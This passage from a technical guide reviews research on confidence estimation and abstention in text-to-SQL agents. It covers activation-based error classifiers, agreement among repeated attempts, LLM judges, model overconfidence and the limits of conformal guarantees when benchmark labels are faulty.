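An agent can also stop before it writes any SQL. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, built a system that does this during schema linking:

1. A small model, trained for the task, writes the names of the tables and columns it thinks the question needs, one token at a time.
2. At each token, small classifiers read the model's internal activations and predict whether it has just taken a wrong turn.
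3. If they predict a wrong turn, the system declines, has another model check the table, or asks the user whether the table is relevant.

The model's own probabilities were close to 1 for both right and wrong names, so they didn't help detect errors. Chen and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples with known answers to limit how often the classifiers miss an error.

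On BIRD, declining made the choice of tables much more reliable:

| Setup | Questions answered | Exactly the right tables, when it answers | Declined needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |
| Declines at every predicted wrong turn | 68.1% | 98.9% | 12.8% |
| Declines only if a second model agrees | 86.9% | 90.8% | 2.2% |

When the system instead asked for help, which it did on about a third of the questions, it found the right tables 96.9% of the time and the right columns 96.0% of the time. Even students without SQL experience could answer most of the system's questions correctly.

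With this help, the model CodeS-15B answered 65.2% of the BIRD questions correctly, up from 58.5% with its usual method. Even with the exact tables and columns from the gold queries, it scored only 66.3%, so about a third of its answers failed for reasons other than the choice of tables and columns, including faulty gold queries.

The method also needs labelled examples from similar databases and access to the model's internals, which companies don't have for models such as Claude or GPT. Dave and colleagues describe a later version, RTS+, whose users reached perfect scores by answering a few questions, but only on selected sets of queries. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) found that a different kind of error detector caught most errors on unfamiliar databases but also rejected many good queries.

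### When every attempt agrees

Comparing repeated attempts works with any model. The agent answers the same question several times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that return the same result as the displayed answer.

Venkat and Anjali examined a confidence score that a production system uses to determine whether to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. The score combined agreement between repeated attempts with checks on tables, joins, numbers and unsupported claims. Nearly all of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from agreement. They then wrote a simpler rule and tested it on Spider 1.0. Under this rule, if no check fails, the system shows the answer when at least four of five attempts agree, shows it with a warning when three agree, and otherwise withholds it.

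| | Original score | Rule based on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers withheld | 49.0% | 8.8% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 54.8% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy of answers shown without a warning | 93.9% | 95.7% |

The new rule withheld far fewer good answers, but it still showed almost two-thirds of the wrong ones, some of them with a warning. Accuracy was already 92.6% with no filter, so the gain was small. Only 73 of the 983 answers were wrong, and a language model did the grading, so these figures are rough.

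Tests with planted mistakes can make such checks look better than they are. When Venkat and Anjali planted mistakes in correct answers, the original score withheld every answer with an invented table or a bad join, and 75% of those with a wrong aggregate, such as a sum in place of an average. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced by itself on BIRD.

Agreement, like a majority vote, fails when all the attempts share a mistake, as one system's attempts did in the patent example from Pham and colleagues. If a pipeline chooses its tables once and writes eight queries from them, all eight results can agree even though the tables are wrong. Searching for tables again for each attempt helps, unless the same misleading name leads the agent to the wrong table every time.

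On 116 of the 544 Spider 2.0-Snow questions, all eight of FlexSQL's candidate queries were wrong. Comparing the candidates can reveal such a failure only if their wrong answers differ. In the chemical example, they would probably all return the same wrong answer of 2 sites, so comparing them would not expose the error.

### How well do models know when they are right?

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation than running it five times, but the model can be far too confident. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini review its queries for 800 BIRD questions, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. Its confidence averaged 97%, but only 47% of the queries were correct.

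Richardson also compared signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Several attempts return the same result | 0.61 |
| Several attempts have identical SQL | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 0.78 |
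| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge it together | 0.82 |

In this test, a query that ran and returned rows was no more likely to be right than one that didn't. Judges did better than checking whether the model's attempts agreed, because judges could examine the calculation. The two judges together did best because they made different mistakes. Their advantage over agreement was larger on simple questions, where the model's attempts often agreed on a wrong answer. Judges did slightly worse than agreement on queries with GROUP BY, which is a concern for company reports because many of them total values by group.

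After Richardson adjusted the two judges' scores on labelled questions, their stated probabilities were off by only about 3 percentage points on average. A system that used all the signals together could answer 27% of the questions and decline the rest, and 24% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 55% if it answered every question.

A company with its own labelled questions can also train a verifier. Richardson's trained verifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 on new ones.

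The models that wrote these queries are old. In the newer test with GPT-5.1, Venkat and Anjali had the model estimate how likely each of its answers was to be right. These estimates gave mixed results on their own, but averaging them with agreement raised the AUROC on Spider 1.0 from 0.75 to 0.84. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for the newest models on large or nested databases.

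### Guarantees depend on the labels

Some methods are meant to guarantee a limit on wrong answers. They use questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold at which, for example, no more than 10% of all questions should get a wrong answer. Declined questions don't count as wrong answers, so the shop agent that gave 10 wrong answers to 100 questions would just meet this limit, even though 14% of the answers it gave were wrong.

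Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a guaranteed limit on wrong answers using Spider-Realistic, a variant of Spider 1.0. The system wrote 50 queries per question and answered only if a large enough share of them returned the same result. Two SQL experts judged the answer wrong for 20.0% of questions with one model and 17.2% with another, about twice the guaranteed limit.

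The threshold was too lenient because wrong queries had passed as correct on the benchmark's single database. Stricter labels, based on several test databases, were not reliable either. The experts found fault with only about 37% of the answers labeled wrong this way, and with 15% to 18% of those labeled correct. A company that sets its threshold on a public benchmark relies on labels with such mistakes, and its own data may also differ from the benchmark's. To know how often its agent is wrong, the company needs people to check a sample of answers to its own questions.
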